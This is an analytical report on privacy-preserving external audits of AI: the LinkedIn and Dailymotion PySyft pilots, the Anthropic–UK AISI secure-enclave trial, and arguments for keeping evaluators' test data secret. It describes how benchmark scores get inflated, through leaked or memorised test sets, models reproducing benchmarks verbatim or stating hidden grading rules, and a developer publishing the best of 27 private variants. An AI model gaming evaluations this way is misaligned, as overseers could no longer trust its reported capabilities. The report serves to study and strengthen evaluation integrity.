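The first phase ended on 11 November 2023, nearly fourteen months after the launch. Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia described the audits in a technical report, *AI transparency in practice* (October 2024). OpenMined summarised the report's findings in *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025), a paper on markets for private data, gives further figures and uses the two audits as its real-world demonstration. Chen, Bandy, Buckley and Bhatia also co-wrote that paper.

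Before the pilots, an outside researcher who wanted such data usually had to travel to a secure facility, use an interface that the company had built for a narrow purpose, or work in a "clean room" that deleted the data and code after a fixed period. In the pilots the researchers stayed at home, three of them in the United States and one in Britain, and the work went through these steps:

1. The platform loaded its records on a PySyft server in its own cloud account. The raw data never left machines that the platform controlled.
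2. The platform gave the researchers mock data, which they could inspect freely.
3. The researchers chose a question, wrote the analysis in Python with ordinary data-science tools and tried it on the mock data.
4. They submitted the code. At Dailymotion they also explained exactly how it would answer the question.
5. The platform reviewed the request. Dailymotion's data governance team examined every query by hand. LinkedIn relied on a privacy budget, which PySyft enforced automatically, though under OpenMined's workflow it could also refuse a question.
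6. The server ran the approved code on the real records, and the researchers received the result and nothing else.

One of the four first collected descriptive statistics from both platforms, and the others used these to plan their own projects. Wagh and colleagues write that nobody could have run a successful query at LinkedIn without mock data.

The mock data also misled them. It was smaller than the real data, and its values followed a bell curve with few outliers, while the real data had long tails and a great many outliers. Suppose an analyst wants the average number of times a post appeared and has to add noise to protect individuals. The analyst must first set a ceiling on the value that any one post can contribute, and the code cuts off any excess. A ceiling of 1,000 would look generous in the mock data, but if a few real posts appeared 500,000 times each, it would discard most of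 their appearances and make the average far too low.

The researchers learned what the real data looked like by sending requests and adjusting their code after each result. Each request used up some of the privacy budget at LinkedIn and staff time at Dailymotion. This was manageable for four researchers with a few questions. An auditor who had to explore an unfamiliar dataset in depth might exhaust the privacy budget, or the staff's patience, before reaching the main question.

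OpenMined says the researchers carried no legal liability for the underlying records because they never saw them. Beers and Toner write that the Dailymotion pilot avoided extensive legal review. This is plausible, and it would be a real saving. But OpenMined also says in its case study that the project demonstrated lower costs of access, and it gives no figures. OpenMined also wrote that PySyft wasn't ready for pilots on private data without its help, so part of the cost was its own staff's time.

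### LinkedIn: which industries reach the top of the feed

LinkedIn supplied about 70 million rows on public posts. According to OpenDP, a project that develops open-source software for differential privacy, each row recorded the top-ranked post in one user's feed in one session. The researchers could therefore see which post came first, but not the posts below it or those the algorithm had considered and left out. They could analyse the rows by industry (in 18 categories), level of education and exposure to job advertisements.

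LinkedIn required the researchers to write their queries with OpenDP's software, which adds noise to a result so that it reveals little about any one person. LinkedIn's data managers set the privacy budget for each query. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020), a paper by LinkedIn staff, describes an earlier system that gives marketers statistics about the site's audience. That system also protects each user's data with noise, and it enforces a strict privacy budget on each analyst. In effect, the audit gave outside researchers much the same kind of access that LinkedIn had designed for marketers.

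The researchers asked how activity differed between industries and whether the choice of recommendation algorithm affected the job advertisements that people saw. Posts from technology, finance and law made up a share of the LinkedIn data two to three times as large as those industries' share of US employment. Service and government sectors were underrepresented by similar factors.

Wagh and colleagues describe this as a skew in who takes part in LinkedIn and, a few lines later, as an example of the "subtle algorithmic biases" that their method can uncover. The data supports only the first description. Software engineers may join LinkedIn more often than bus drivers do, or post more often once they have joined. The algorithm might also favour their posts, but to show that, a researcher would need to know which posts were available for each feed and how often the algorithm put each industry's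 posts first. The log contains only the posts that the algorithm chose. US employment is also a poor baseline if the rows include members in other countries.

### The noise on one count

Each row in LinkedIn's data represents a session, but differential privacy protects people. One person can have many sessions, which changes how much noise a result needs. Neither Wagh and colleagues nor OpenDP published the size of LinkedIn's privacy budget, so the numbers in this example are invented.

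Suppose a researcher wants to know in how many sessions the top post came from the construction industry. The true answer is 12,000, and the query has a budget of ε = 0.5. The standard method draws random noise x from the Laplace distribution, which has the density

p(x) = (1/2b) · e^(−|x|/b), with b = Δ/ε.

Here b is the average size of the noise, and Δ is the most that removing one person could change the true count. The formula works because removing someone changes the probability of any published answer by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε, the limit that differential privacy sets.

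If every member had one session, Δ would be 1 and the noise would average 2, which is trivial beside 12,000 sessions. But a member who opened the feed 200 times could account for 200 of those sessions. To protect that person, Δ has to be 200, and the noise then averages 400. The error would exceed 1,200, a tenth of the true count, about one time in twenty.

| Most sessions one member can contribute | Average noise at ε = 0.5 | As a share of a count of 12,000 | As a share of a count of 600 |
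|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 40 | 0.3% | 7% |
| 200 | 400 | 3% | 67% |

The middle row shows the usual remedy, which is to count at most 20 sessions per member. This cuts the noise to a tenth of its former size but leaves out most of what the heaviest users did. If recruiters open LinkedIn more than anyone else, as seems likely, a result about job advertisements would underrepresent them.

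A careless analyst could avoid both problems by setting Δ to 1 and treating each session as a different person. The published number would look very accurate, but the effective budget for the member with 200 sessions would be 200 × 0.5 = 100, and a factor of e^100 gives no protection. A promise to protect each session is therefore much weaker than a promise to protect each person. LinkedIn's 2020 system protected people. Descriptions of the audit also refer to individuals, but they don't state the cap on sessions per person that protecting individuals would require.

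All of the researcher's queries share one budget. If the researcher split a total budget of 0.5 evenly across ten separate counts, each would get 0.05, and at 200 sessions per member the noise in each count would average 4,000. A breakdown by industry uses the budget much more efficiently. Each session's top post falls into one industry, so removing a member changes the 18 industry counts by at most 200 altogether. The researcher can therefore publish all 18 counts, with average noise of 400 each, using the same budget as a single query.

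With 70 million rows, an average industry has nearly four million, and an error of 400 is about 0.01 per cent of that, so LinkedIn's industry comparison could be clear despite the noise. A study of discrimination would usually need much smaller groups, such as people with a particular qualification in one occupation who saw a particular kind of job advertisement, and noise of the same size could hide the effect in those groups.

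### Dailymotion: suggestive videos

Dailymotion provided 10 million records of video recommendations. The records included each video's ID, title and tags, how strongly Dailymotion's algorithms recommended it, and a "suggestiveness score" that the platform calculates from signs of violence and sexual content. The researchers wanted to know whether the algorithms promoted suggestive videos more than others.

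Sources differ on whether the Dailymotion audit used differential privacy. Wagh and colleagues write that Dailymotion, unlike LinkedIn, chose to approve each query manually instead. OpenMined's case study says that the researchers' queries had differential privacy guarantees and makes no exception for Dailymotion, and Wagh and colleagues themselves call one of the Dailymotion calculations "differentially private". The researchers may have chosen to add noise to that calculation themselves. Wagh and colleagues' direct comparison of the two platforms is the most specific evidence, and it suggests that LinkedIn required differential privacy and Dailymotion didn't. If so, Dailymotion's users depended on the reviewers to notice any query that could single somebody out.

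Dailymotion had three recommendation algorithms in the data. Algorithm A handled 77 per cent of the traffic and recommended videos across the whole range of suggestiveness. Algorithms B and C recommended only videos that scored below 0.5. Wagh and colleagues think this suggests a deliberate policy, perhaps to reassure advertisers or to comply with regulations. The difference might also come from where on the site each algorithm was used, since one that serves sports pages would rarely have a suggestive video to recommend. The log did not contain enough information to settle the question, though Dailymotion's staff could presumably have answered it easily.

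Beers and Toner report that, overall, Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content. This finding depends on a score that Dailymotion designed and calculated, and nobody outside the company checked whether the score rated videos correctly.

The score also has little to do with the reason for the audit. The Call's supporters wanted to understand how people come across terrorist and violent extremist content, but an extremist recruiting speech may contain neither violence nor sex. Neither audit measured extremist content directly or followed users over time to see whether recommendations changed what they watched. Suggestive videos were perhaps a sensible choice for a first trial because the platform already had a score for them.

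### How concentrated the recommendations were

The best-known result from the project is that 10 per cent of Dailymotion's videos received 75 per cent of its recommendations. The figures that Wagh and colleagues give show that it applies to Algorithm A, the main one. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If n videos receive x₁ to xₙ recommendations, with an average of x̄, the coefficient is

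G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

It is 0 when every video gets the same number of recommendations, and it approaches 1 when a single video gets them all.

| System | Gini coefficient | Share going to the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Dailymotion, Algorithm A | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, Algorithm B | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% |
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranker | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% |

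The 75 per cent figure means that a video in Algorithm A's top tenth received, on average, 27 times as many recommendations as a video outside it. That share implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.65, so the reported share and coefficient are consistent. The margins of error for LinkedIn's two rankers overlap, and the table gives little evidence that the newer one concentrated attention more than the older one.

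OpenMined's summary says that LinkedIn spreads content more evenly than Dailymotion, but the two results are hard to compare. OpenMined describes LinkedIn's result as a spread across users and Dailymotion's as a spread across videos, which may be different quantities. LinkedIn's data covers only the first post in each feed, while Dailymotion's covers recommendations in general. The platforms also serve different purposes, and a feed made up largely of posts from a person's own contacts would naturally spread attention more widely than a page of popular videos.

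Both logs also omit anything the algorithms never showed. If Dailymotion's algorithm never recommended most of the catalogue, the real concentration was higher than 0.68. A high figure also doesn't establish that the algorithm caused the concentration, since viewers searching on their own might choose the same few videos. A randomly chosen comparison group like Twitter's would have helped answer this question.

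### How independent the audits were

Wagh and colleagues' 2025 paper calls the auditors "four independent researchers", and OpenMined's case study calls them external. But the 2025 paper also lists the technical report's four authors under the OpenMined Foundation. They may have joined after the audits, although Bandy co-wrote OpenMined's June 2023 guide to auditing AI models, five months before the first phase ended. Buckley co-wrote OpenMined's November 2024 report on the enclave trial.

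Four people ran the queries and four wrote the report, but it isn't certain that they were the same four. If they were, at least one of them was working with OpenMined, whose software was being tested, during the trial. That wouldn't make them any less independent of Dailymotion, but it would weaken the claim that the software works for outsiders, because OpenMined's colleagues would know how to get around its faults and had an interest in its success. A researcher with no connection to OpenMined would have tested that claim better, and so would an auditor whose findings embarrassed the platform.

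As in any remote data science, the researchers had to trust the platforms to supply complete logs, since the platforms selected the records and columns. The platforms could also turn down any question. OpenMined's accounts of the pilots don't mention any refusals, so it's hard to tell whether this power affected the results. The released results were mild, which would be expected whether or not the platforms had refused questions.

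The researchers studied records of a recommendation algorithm's past choices and never queried the algorithm. With access to it, they could have invented a user, such as a lonely nineteen-year-old who watches one video about immigration, and followed the recommendations from there. Records can't show what the algorithm would do in a case that hasn't come up or that the platform has left out of the data.

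The pilots also used less privacy technology than the descriptions of them suggest. The partners had planned to combine remote execution and differential privacy with secure multi-party computation and federated learning, which trains a shared model on data that stays with its several owners. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* uses the audits to illustrate a system that enforces rules on data use "cryptographically rather than contractually". But each audit produced its results on a single server, with login controls and either noise or manual review, and no cryptographic method hid anything from that server. This was reasonable, because the data belonged to the platform that ran the server and nobody else had a secret to protect. However, the pilots didn't test the tools that an evaluator with a confidential test set would need.

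The audits produced a useful result: a willing platform can let outsiders compute statistics on tens of millions of records about its users without handing the records over. They provide much less evidence about intellectual property, since neither platform had to expose its algorithm to anyone. Two audits of logs are not enough to support the conclusion in OpenMined's case study that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers to external oversight of AI systems".

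### No second phase

The launch partners had imagined later phases with more platforms, other funders and eventually a system ready for routine use. After the first phase, the technical report recommended studying more platforms, tracing how content moves between them and adding other sources of data on real-world effects. All three would have brought the work closer to the question of radicalisation.

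The Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025), an entry about OpenMined's project, says only that participants "would like to" turn the project into a global research network in future phases. No second phase seems to have followed. The Christchurch Call's next technical partnership was with ROOST, a consortium that Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord set up to provide free safety tools. The partnership helps companies find and review terrorist material but doesn't give outsiders a way to audit an algorithm.

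Beers and Toner mention two other uses of OpenMined's software: a trial with Reddit to give researchers bulk access to its data, and a project in which the statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy analyse their data jointly. Both concern access to data, as the LinkedIn and Dailymotion pilots did. For audits of AI models, OpenMined turned to a case in which the developer would have to run the evaluator's secret questions without reading them.

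## The 2024 secure-hardware trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute

While OpenMined was still running the Christchurch Call pilots, it gained a second government partner, the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), formed that summer to evaluate the most advanced models. The Taskforce announced on 30 October that OpenMined would build infrastructure to "facilitate AI safety research across governments and AI research organisations". Neither the Taskforce nor OpenMined mentioned secure enclaves in their announcements. Several large AI companies had promised the Taskforce early and deeper access to their models, but this left open how a government could put hazardous questions to a company's model without showing the company the questions.

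The Taskforce's work soon passed to the new AI Safety Institute (AISI), now called the AI Security Institute. In 2024, staff from AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined tested a possible solution to that problem. In the earlier work at LinkedIn and Dailymotion, the platforms owned all the sensitive material and the researchers brought only code. In the new trial, the evaluator's own questions and the developer's model both went into a single secure enclave, whose encrypted memory should prevent either party or the cloud operator from reading them.

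AISI also helped with a project that used OpenMined's software without an enclave. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes how an evaluator searched more than 200,000 private documents held by EleutherAI for mentions of three biological agents, chosen as fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. The documents included a non-public dataset from AISI. The search found 79 per cent of the relevant documents on the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* but only 57 per cent of those on influenza. As in other remote data science, EleutherAI could read the evaluator's code, and it inspected the results before releasing a summary.

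### The machines and the stand-ins

Trask and colleagues reported on the enclave trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, which OpenMined published in November 2024. The trial used GPT-2, which anyone can download, in place of a secret Anthropic model, and five rows from CAMEL Biology, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of AISI's secret test.

Anthropic and AISI each set up a cluster of at least two machines, with at least eight processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. Each cluster ran a PySyft server that held the party's asset and a mock version of it. The enclave was separate from both clusters and ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It combined AMD's technology for encrypting a machine's working memory with an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models) to support this kind of protection. NVIDIA's GPU enclave was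 still in public beta.

The three servers also had to be able to reach each other. One party proposed each connection, both parties approved it, and the firewall had to admit traffic from that partner. A company that guards valuable weights has good reason to dislike new openings in its firewall. OpenMined later listed avoiding such openings among the practical problems that academic work on privacy technology had largely overlooked.

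Attestation services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the signed reports on the enclave's software and hardware. Trask and colleagues say that this arrangement doesn't require anybody to trust the cloud provider, and that anyone the parties trust could run the attestation service. In the trial, however, Microsoft both hosted the enclave and ran one of the two attestation services, so a party that distrusted Microsoft would have had to check the signatures some other way.

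### From mock assets to shutdown

A researcher at either organisation could propose an evaluation. AISI supplied the code for this one, according to Beers and Toner. The process had four steps:

1. Inspect the mock assets. The researcher studied the mock versions of the model and the dataset.
2. Write and submit the code. The researcher developed the evaluation in Python on the mock assets, with no restriction on outside software packages. The submission also contained explicit policies on what could go in, what could come out and how the program could run.
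3. Review and approve. Staff at both organisations read the code and the policies, and could check the enclave's attestation against the values they expected. They then signed the code without seeing each other's data. A shared log let them review every action in the project.
4. Execute and shut down. The software tied the enclave to the approved project, sent the model and the questions there over an encrypted channel, and ran the code. Only the researcher who had started the run received the result. The enclave then erased what remained and shut down.

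Each side therefore had a veto, and the enclave would run only code that both had signed. Trask and colleagues considered enclaves well studied already. They mainly wanted to know whether two organisations with different ideas about what should stay confidential could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement.

The code only ran the model on the questions. Trask and colleagues left out the rest of a normal evaluation because existing Python tools, including AISI's own Inspect, already handle it. They report no score for GPT-2, though a score on five questions would have meant little. But AISI's real biology tests also need grading, and keeping them private would require the enclave to hold the grading model and its rubric as well, which the trial didn't try.

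### What took 28 minutes

Everyone involved joined a call to put the evaluation together, approve it and run it, which took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the code and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4 per cent. People needed the rest to settle what would run and agree to it.

Trask and colleagues were not very interested in the shorter figure. They attributed the delay to immature code, which more engineering could speed up, and cited an estimate that a GPU enclave by itself slows a computation by less than 5 per cent. They offered the time people had spent as a baseline for later work to improve on.

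A real test would divide the time between people and machines differently. The trial put only five questions to GPT-2, which gave the enclave almost nothing to do. Thousands of questions to a large model could keep the enclave busy for hours without taking people much longer to agree on. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues nevertheless cite the 2024 trial to support their view that legal agreements and code review now delay secure evaluations more than computing overhead does. The trial is some evidence that review takes time, but it provides very little evidence about computing overhead at scale, and the 28 minutes included no legal work.

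The time spent before the call is also missing. Trask and colleagues had proposed to assess how far the participants trusted the system, how much time and effort it took to use, and how long each organisation needed to approve the pilot internally. They give a measurement only for the time and effort of using the system. The approvals are probably the slowest part, particularly for a company deciding whether to let its best model leave its own servers.

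Beers and Toner write that running the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and the dataset were in the enclave, which is roughly the stage that Trask and colleagues timed at just over a minute. Two hours might be a very cautious upper limit, or it might cover a longer session that included setup and discussion. The report that Beers and Toner cite for the trial contains no such figure. The 28 minutes and the 1 minute 11 seconds are more useful because Trask and colleagues explain what each includes.

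Neither figure shows how long two organisations would need on their own. Of the report's 33 authors, 28 were at OpenMined, four at Anthropic and one, Ishan Mishra, at AISI. Mishra had co-written OpenMined's 2023 guide to auditing AI models. AISI was therefore using software that at least one of its staff already knew, and the people who had built it were available to help.

### The request for a lock icon

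The participants complained that the process had exposed them to a lot of technical detail, and they wanted features that would summarise the enclave's guarantees more simply and intuitively. On the call, people mentioned the lock icon in a web browser, which indicates that a connection is secure without showing the certificates behind it.

Participants in an earlier OpenMined design project had made a similar complaint. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* describes the project's interviews and workshops, held between 2021 and 2023 with AI companies, nonprofits, policy advisers and academics. Many participants were keen on enclaves, but certificates and attestations did little to help their organisations decide whether to trust a particular arrangement. The project's prototypes included a shared workspace for the purpose and rules of an evaluation, a page where each party could vote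 on a proposed computation, and a simplified view of the computation's progress for people who don't read code. These ideas later informed the trial with Anthropic and AISI.

A lock icon for enclaves would be harder to build than the comparison with browsers suggests. A browser can show its lock because browser makers maintain lists of authorities whose certificates they accept. For audits, somebody would have to decide which versions of the enclave software are safe, and both the developer and the evaluator would have to accept that judgement. The icon would also have limited meaning, just as a browser's lock can appear on a fraudulent website. It could show that the approved code had run, but not that the test was well designed.

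### What remained visible or untested

The evaluator could see GPT-2's full architecture, which was harmless only because the model was already public. Trask and colleagues were working on a fix based on deferred execution, in which a researcher writes instructions for a model that run later and elsewhere. Bucknall and colleagues considered it a significant limitation that the trial exposed the architecture and covered only benchmarking, which means scoring a model on a fixed set of questions. They described the trial as an early stage in developing such methods.

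AISI's secrecy was also incomplete, because Anthropic could read the code that AISI used to feed questions into the model. This matters much more if the code contains the scoring rules than if it only sends each question and collects the answer. An evaluator could move some of these rules into the hidden dataset, but the developer would then be approving a program whose behaviour depended on instructions it couldn't read.

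The public stand-ins also hid the problem of proving which weights an enclave has loaded, since anyone can check GPT-2 against the published copy.

Meanwhile, AISI and its American counterpart evaluated one of Anthropic's real models, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before its release on 22 October 2024, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* records. The enclave trial was an experiment alongside that work and did not replace it.

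The trial used a single enclave and a model that was tiny by 2024 standards. A frontier model needs many GPUs working together, and Trask and colleagues warned that this creates new ways for information to leak. For example, the timing of messages between the chips could reveal something about the model's design. They also left open how to schedule a long evaluation across a group of enclaves, how the parties would follow its progress and how they would divide the cost. Their report describes no attempt to break into the enclave.

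### Can companies still refuse?

Beers and Toner concluded from this trial and the Christchurch Call audits that AI companies can "no longer use privacy, security, and IP [intellectual property] as conclusive excuses" for keeping out external researchers.

The use of stand-ins does not defeat this argument on its own. One working example is enough to refute the claim that no outsider can test a company's model on secret questions unless somebody gives up a secret. GPT-2 serves nearly as well as Claude for this purpose, because the enclave handles both as files of numbers. The trial did show that a company and a government institute could approve and run a test through a system designed to keep the weights from the institute and the questions from the company.

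Companies can still make the weaker claim that the risk of using such a system is too high, and the trial does much less to answer it. If GPT-2 or the five questions had leaked, nobody would have lost anything, so neither organisation's lawyers or security staff had to decide whether to trust the enclave with something valuable. A reluctant company would mainly be refusing to give that trust.

Beers and Toner acknowledge the stand-ins and the engineering still to do. But their claim that "the foundational research challenges have already been addressed" doesn't fit the report they were describing. In it, Trask and colleagues wrote that leaks between GPUs "must be researched and addressed", and they left hiding a model's architecture to future investigation. In early 2025, a company could have cited OpenMined's own report as a reason not to put its best model into an enclave.

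The word "conclusive" can be read more modestly, to mean that a company may still refuse but must explain which secret the proposed method would expose. That demand is reasonable, and after the LinkedIn and Dailymotion audits a company would struggle to name such a secret for statistics on user logs. For the weights of a frontier model, the evidence did not yet support the conclusion. OpenMined itself later wrote, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that the 2024 trial gave useful feedback but missed the "central milestone" of two organisations using an enclave to protect material that was actually confidential.

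Beers and Toner were also connected to the project. Both worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose Foundational Research Grants programme had supported OpenMined. Toner directed that programme, and in September 2024 she appeared with Trask in a CSET webinar on the technology. These ties don't make their reasoning wrong, but they mean that their article, unlike the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, is not an outside assessment.

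OpenMined's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs*, a summary of the article, repeats the conclusion without its qualifications. It says that the biology dataset remained private to AISI and the model weights to Anthropic, but does not mention that both were already public.

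## The 2025 case for hiding test data as well as weights, and the competing designs

Bucknall and colleagues published their position paper in March 2025, four months after OpenMined's report on the enclave trial. They argued that an external evaluation of a proprietary model can't be effective unless it protects both sides' secrets, a condition they call mutual privacy. In their view, the methods in use and most proposals since 2020 protected the developer's secrets but offered the evaluator at most a promise of confidentiality.

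### The argument, premise by premise

The case goes in five steps:

1. Evaluators need things that developers prefer to keep private, such as a copy of the model without safeguards.
2. Evaluators have secrets of their own. A developer that knows the questions or the scoring method can raise its score without improving its model, and some questions are dangerous in themselves.
3. Developers want assurance that an evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and handling its access securely, but watching it work would expose its secrets.
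4. Current practice settles these conflicts in the developer's favour. The evaluator usually gets much the same API access as a customer, with no way to check for logging.
5. The evaluator therefore either lacks information it needs or can't be sure that its test stayed intact, and nobody can fully rely on the result.

Bucknall and colleagues also state the problem in set notation. The developer M and the evaluator E each have a private set P, which they want to keep from the other, and a required set R, which they want from the other. A mutual privacy problem exists when

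Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅ and Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅.

In the biology test, the left-hand condition holds because the institute wants to use the model without its safety training, which the company is reluctant to share. The right-hand condition is less clear. Bucknall and colleagues concede that a developer may have no need to see the questions. It needs to know that the evaluator is behaving properly, which involves the evaluator's secrets only because the usual way to check is to watch. If independent biologists vouched for the questions, the overlap would shrink or disappear. The definition also leaves out the most common way for a test to leak, which is that an API sends every question to the company's servers whether or not the company wants it.

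Bucknall and colleagues partly blame the fact that these evaluations are voluntary. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline the evaluation without penalty, so the evaluator has little power to insist on privacy. They warn that a badly drafted legal duty could reverse the imbalance and put the developer's weights at risk.

Their short-term recommendations are modest. A developer could give each version of a model an arbitrary identifier, which would tell evaluators and customers whether they were using the same version without revealing anything else about it. For the longer term, they suggest cryptographic methods, hardware such as enclaves, or a neutral intermediary that sees everything. An intermediary needs no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and somebody would still have to oversee the intermediary. They knew of no cryptographic work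 on proving that an API's operator keeps no logs.

Bucknall and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that evaluations should be open so that outsiders can judge their quality. They find this compelling, and propose an accreditation body for evaluators and more openness in less sensitive fields. The second is that a developer who understands a test can help with it. After the evaluation group ARC, now METR, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead give the evaluator more access and information. The evaluator might still waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they think independence may be worth that.

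### How much a leak changes a score

The second premise depends on how far exposure really distorts a result. Suppose a model would get 40 per cent of a test right honestly, and 95 per cent of any questions that have leaked into its training. If a fraction f of the test has leaked, the expected score is

0.40 + f × (0.95 − 0.40).

Leaking one question in twenty raises the score by 2.75 points. On a 500-question test, the score varies by about 2.2 points by chance (one standard error), so the evaluator couldn't detect a leak of this size from the total score.

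Whether a model memorises a leaked question depends largely on how often the question appears in its training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by training small language models (34 million to 344 million parameters) on text with between 0 and 3,162 added copies of the test set from MATH, a public collection of competition problems. With up to ten copies, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, the gains disappeared at every level of contamination, so the models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics.

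A hundred copies is a very large amount of test data for models this small. By the study's figures, the test set contains about 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the largest model trained on nearly 7 billion, so 100 copies made up about 2 per cent of its training text. For the smallest model they made up about a fifth. An accidental log of one audit would supply a single copy, which hardly changed these models' scores, though it made them noticeably better at predicting the reference solutions. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but further training on fresh text diluted the effect. All the models were tiny compared with a commercial one, so the experiment doesn't show what a single leaked copy would do to a frontier model.

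Some released models have memorised whole tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment on four public base models, which have not had the final training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a public benchmark, then let it keep writing after it answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a Baidu model, wrote out other questions from the same test set word for word, with the reference answers. It reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of coding problems, including the original's misspelling of "example" in one problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 per cent.

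The researchers then marked every reproduced question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell by 16.6 points, from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell by 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh, because ERNIE would presumably have solved some of those questions without memorising them, but it also misses any question that a model had memorised only loosely.

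The same paper has some evidence on scoring rules, which an evaluator may guard even more closely than the questions. Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks, checks an agent's work with hidden tests, whose rules are sometimes missing from the instructions. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such unseen rules while working in 9 of 63 cases, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge counted these cases, so individual ones may be wrong.

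This evidence concerns leaks into training data in general, and none of it shows that a developer trained on questions an outside evaluator had sent through an API. Such a leak would probably also be weaker, because the evaluator usually keeps the reference answers, so the logs would contain only the questions and the model's replies, though a developer who wanted to cheat could hire experts to answer the questions.

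### Private variants and the FrontierMath dispute

Arguments for secret tests often cite two controversies, neither of which is mainly about leaked questions. Trask and colleagues open their 2026 paper with one of them, reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025). A frontier developer tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models answered better, and then published the top scorer.

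Choosing the best of many attempts inflates a score even if no question leaks. If all 27 variants were equally good and each score carried an independent random error, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average. Running the test inside an enclave would not prevent this, because a developer could run it there 27 times and publish one result. Somebody would have to limit the number of runs or publish all the results, so the solution depends on who controls the audit.

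FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, compared with around 2 per cent for earlier models. It then emerged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to a large part of the problems and solutions. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch acknowledged that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that Epoch was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI so that it could check results independently.

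No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke this agreement, but outsiders could not check a verbal promise about a result that surprised them, which is the situation Bucknall and colleagues describe. However, OpenAI had the problems because it had paid for them, and no privacy technology protects a test that its owner has agreed to share. Disclosing the funding at the start and reporting the score on the withheld problems would have answered most of the complaints.

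### Contracts, promises and freshly written tests

The position paper's title calls mutual privacy "necessary", a stronger claim than its argument supports. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators' needs vary from case to case, and they suggest matching the secrecy of an evaluation to the sensitivity of its subject.

The paper is also more willing to rely on contracts to restrain evaluators than to restrain developers. It says that "comprehensive legal agreements" could plausibly stop evaluators from using output probabilities to uncover a model's hidden details, but it doesn't accept a developer's no-logging promise on the same terms. There is a decent reason for the difference, since a contract deters people when somebody might catch them breaking it. An evaluator who tries to extract a model's secrets has to send a systematic pattern of queries, which the developer might detect,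 while a developer who trains on logged questions does so on its own machines, where the evaluator can't see it. A no-logging promise is still weak evidence, because a developer with many employees and a reputation to protect runs some risk in breaking it.

An evaluator could also write a new test for each audit. If the developer has already fixed the model, it can no longer train that model on the questions, so seeing them doesn't affect the score. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, and any later change to the weights would make the proof fail. This is a fairly clean counterexample to the claim that hiding test data is necessary, at least for the problem of contamination.

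But the developer can train its next model on the questions, so each test works properly only once. For the biology test, experts would have to write hundreds of new questions and rubrics each time and recalibrate the automatic grader. The institute could also no longer compare two models on the same questions, which it often wants to do. And a new question about a dangerous pathogen is as hazardous as an old one, so writing new questions doesn't make them safe to keep on a company's servers.

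Simpler revisions to a test help less than the MATH experiment suggests, in which rewording the questions completely defeated memorisation. In the *Benchleaking* replication of another test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8 per cent on 89 coding tasks and 62.5 per cent on modified versions of them. The modified versions exposed some overfitting, but a developer could still train on many similar tasks, which raises scores without any exact question leaking.

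Mutual secrecy is therefore close to necessary when a test is hazardous or expensive and the evaluator plans to reuse it. For a cheap test on a harmless subject, new questions and a commitment to the weights would be enough. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, written the same month as the position paper, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) recommend combining methods, with enclaves, testing on the developer's premises and non-disclosure agreements each covering some of the risk. They consider on-site testing the best format but unfeasible for now.

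### An audit inside an ordinary processor

Several groups have built or proposed tests that hide something from each side. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built one of the more complete versions at the University of Cambridge, described in *Attestable Audits* (2025). As in the 2024 trial, the model, the test code and the questions go into one enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the code in a sandbox so that neither party's software can interfere with the rest of the system. It releases one overall score and publishes a signed record that ties the score to fingerprints of the model and the test.

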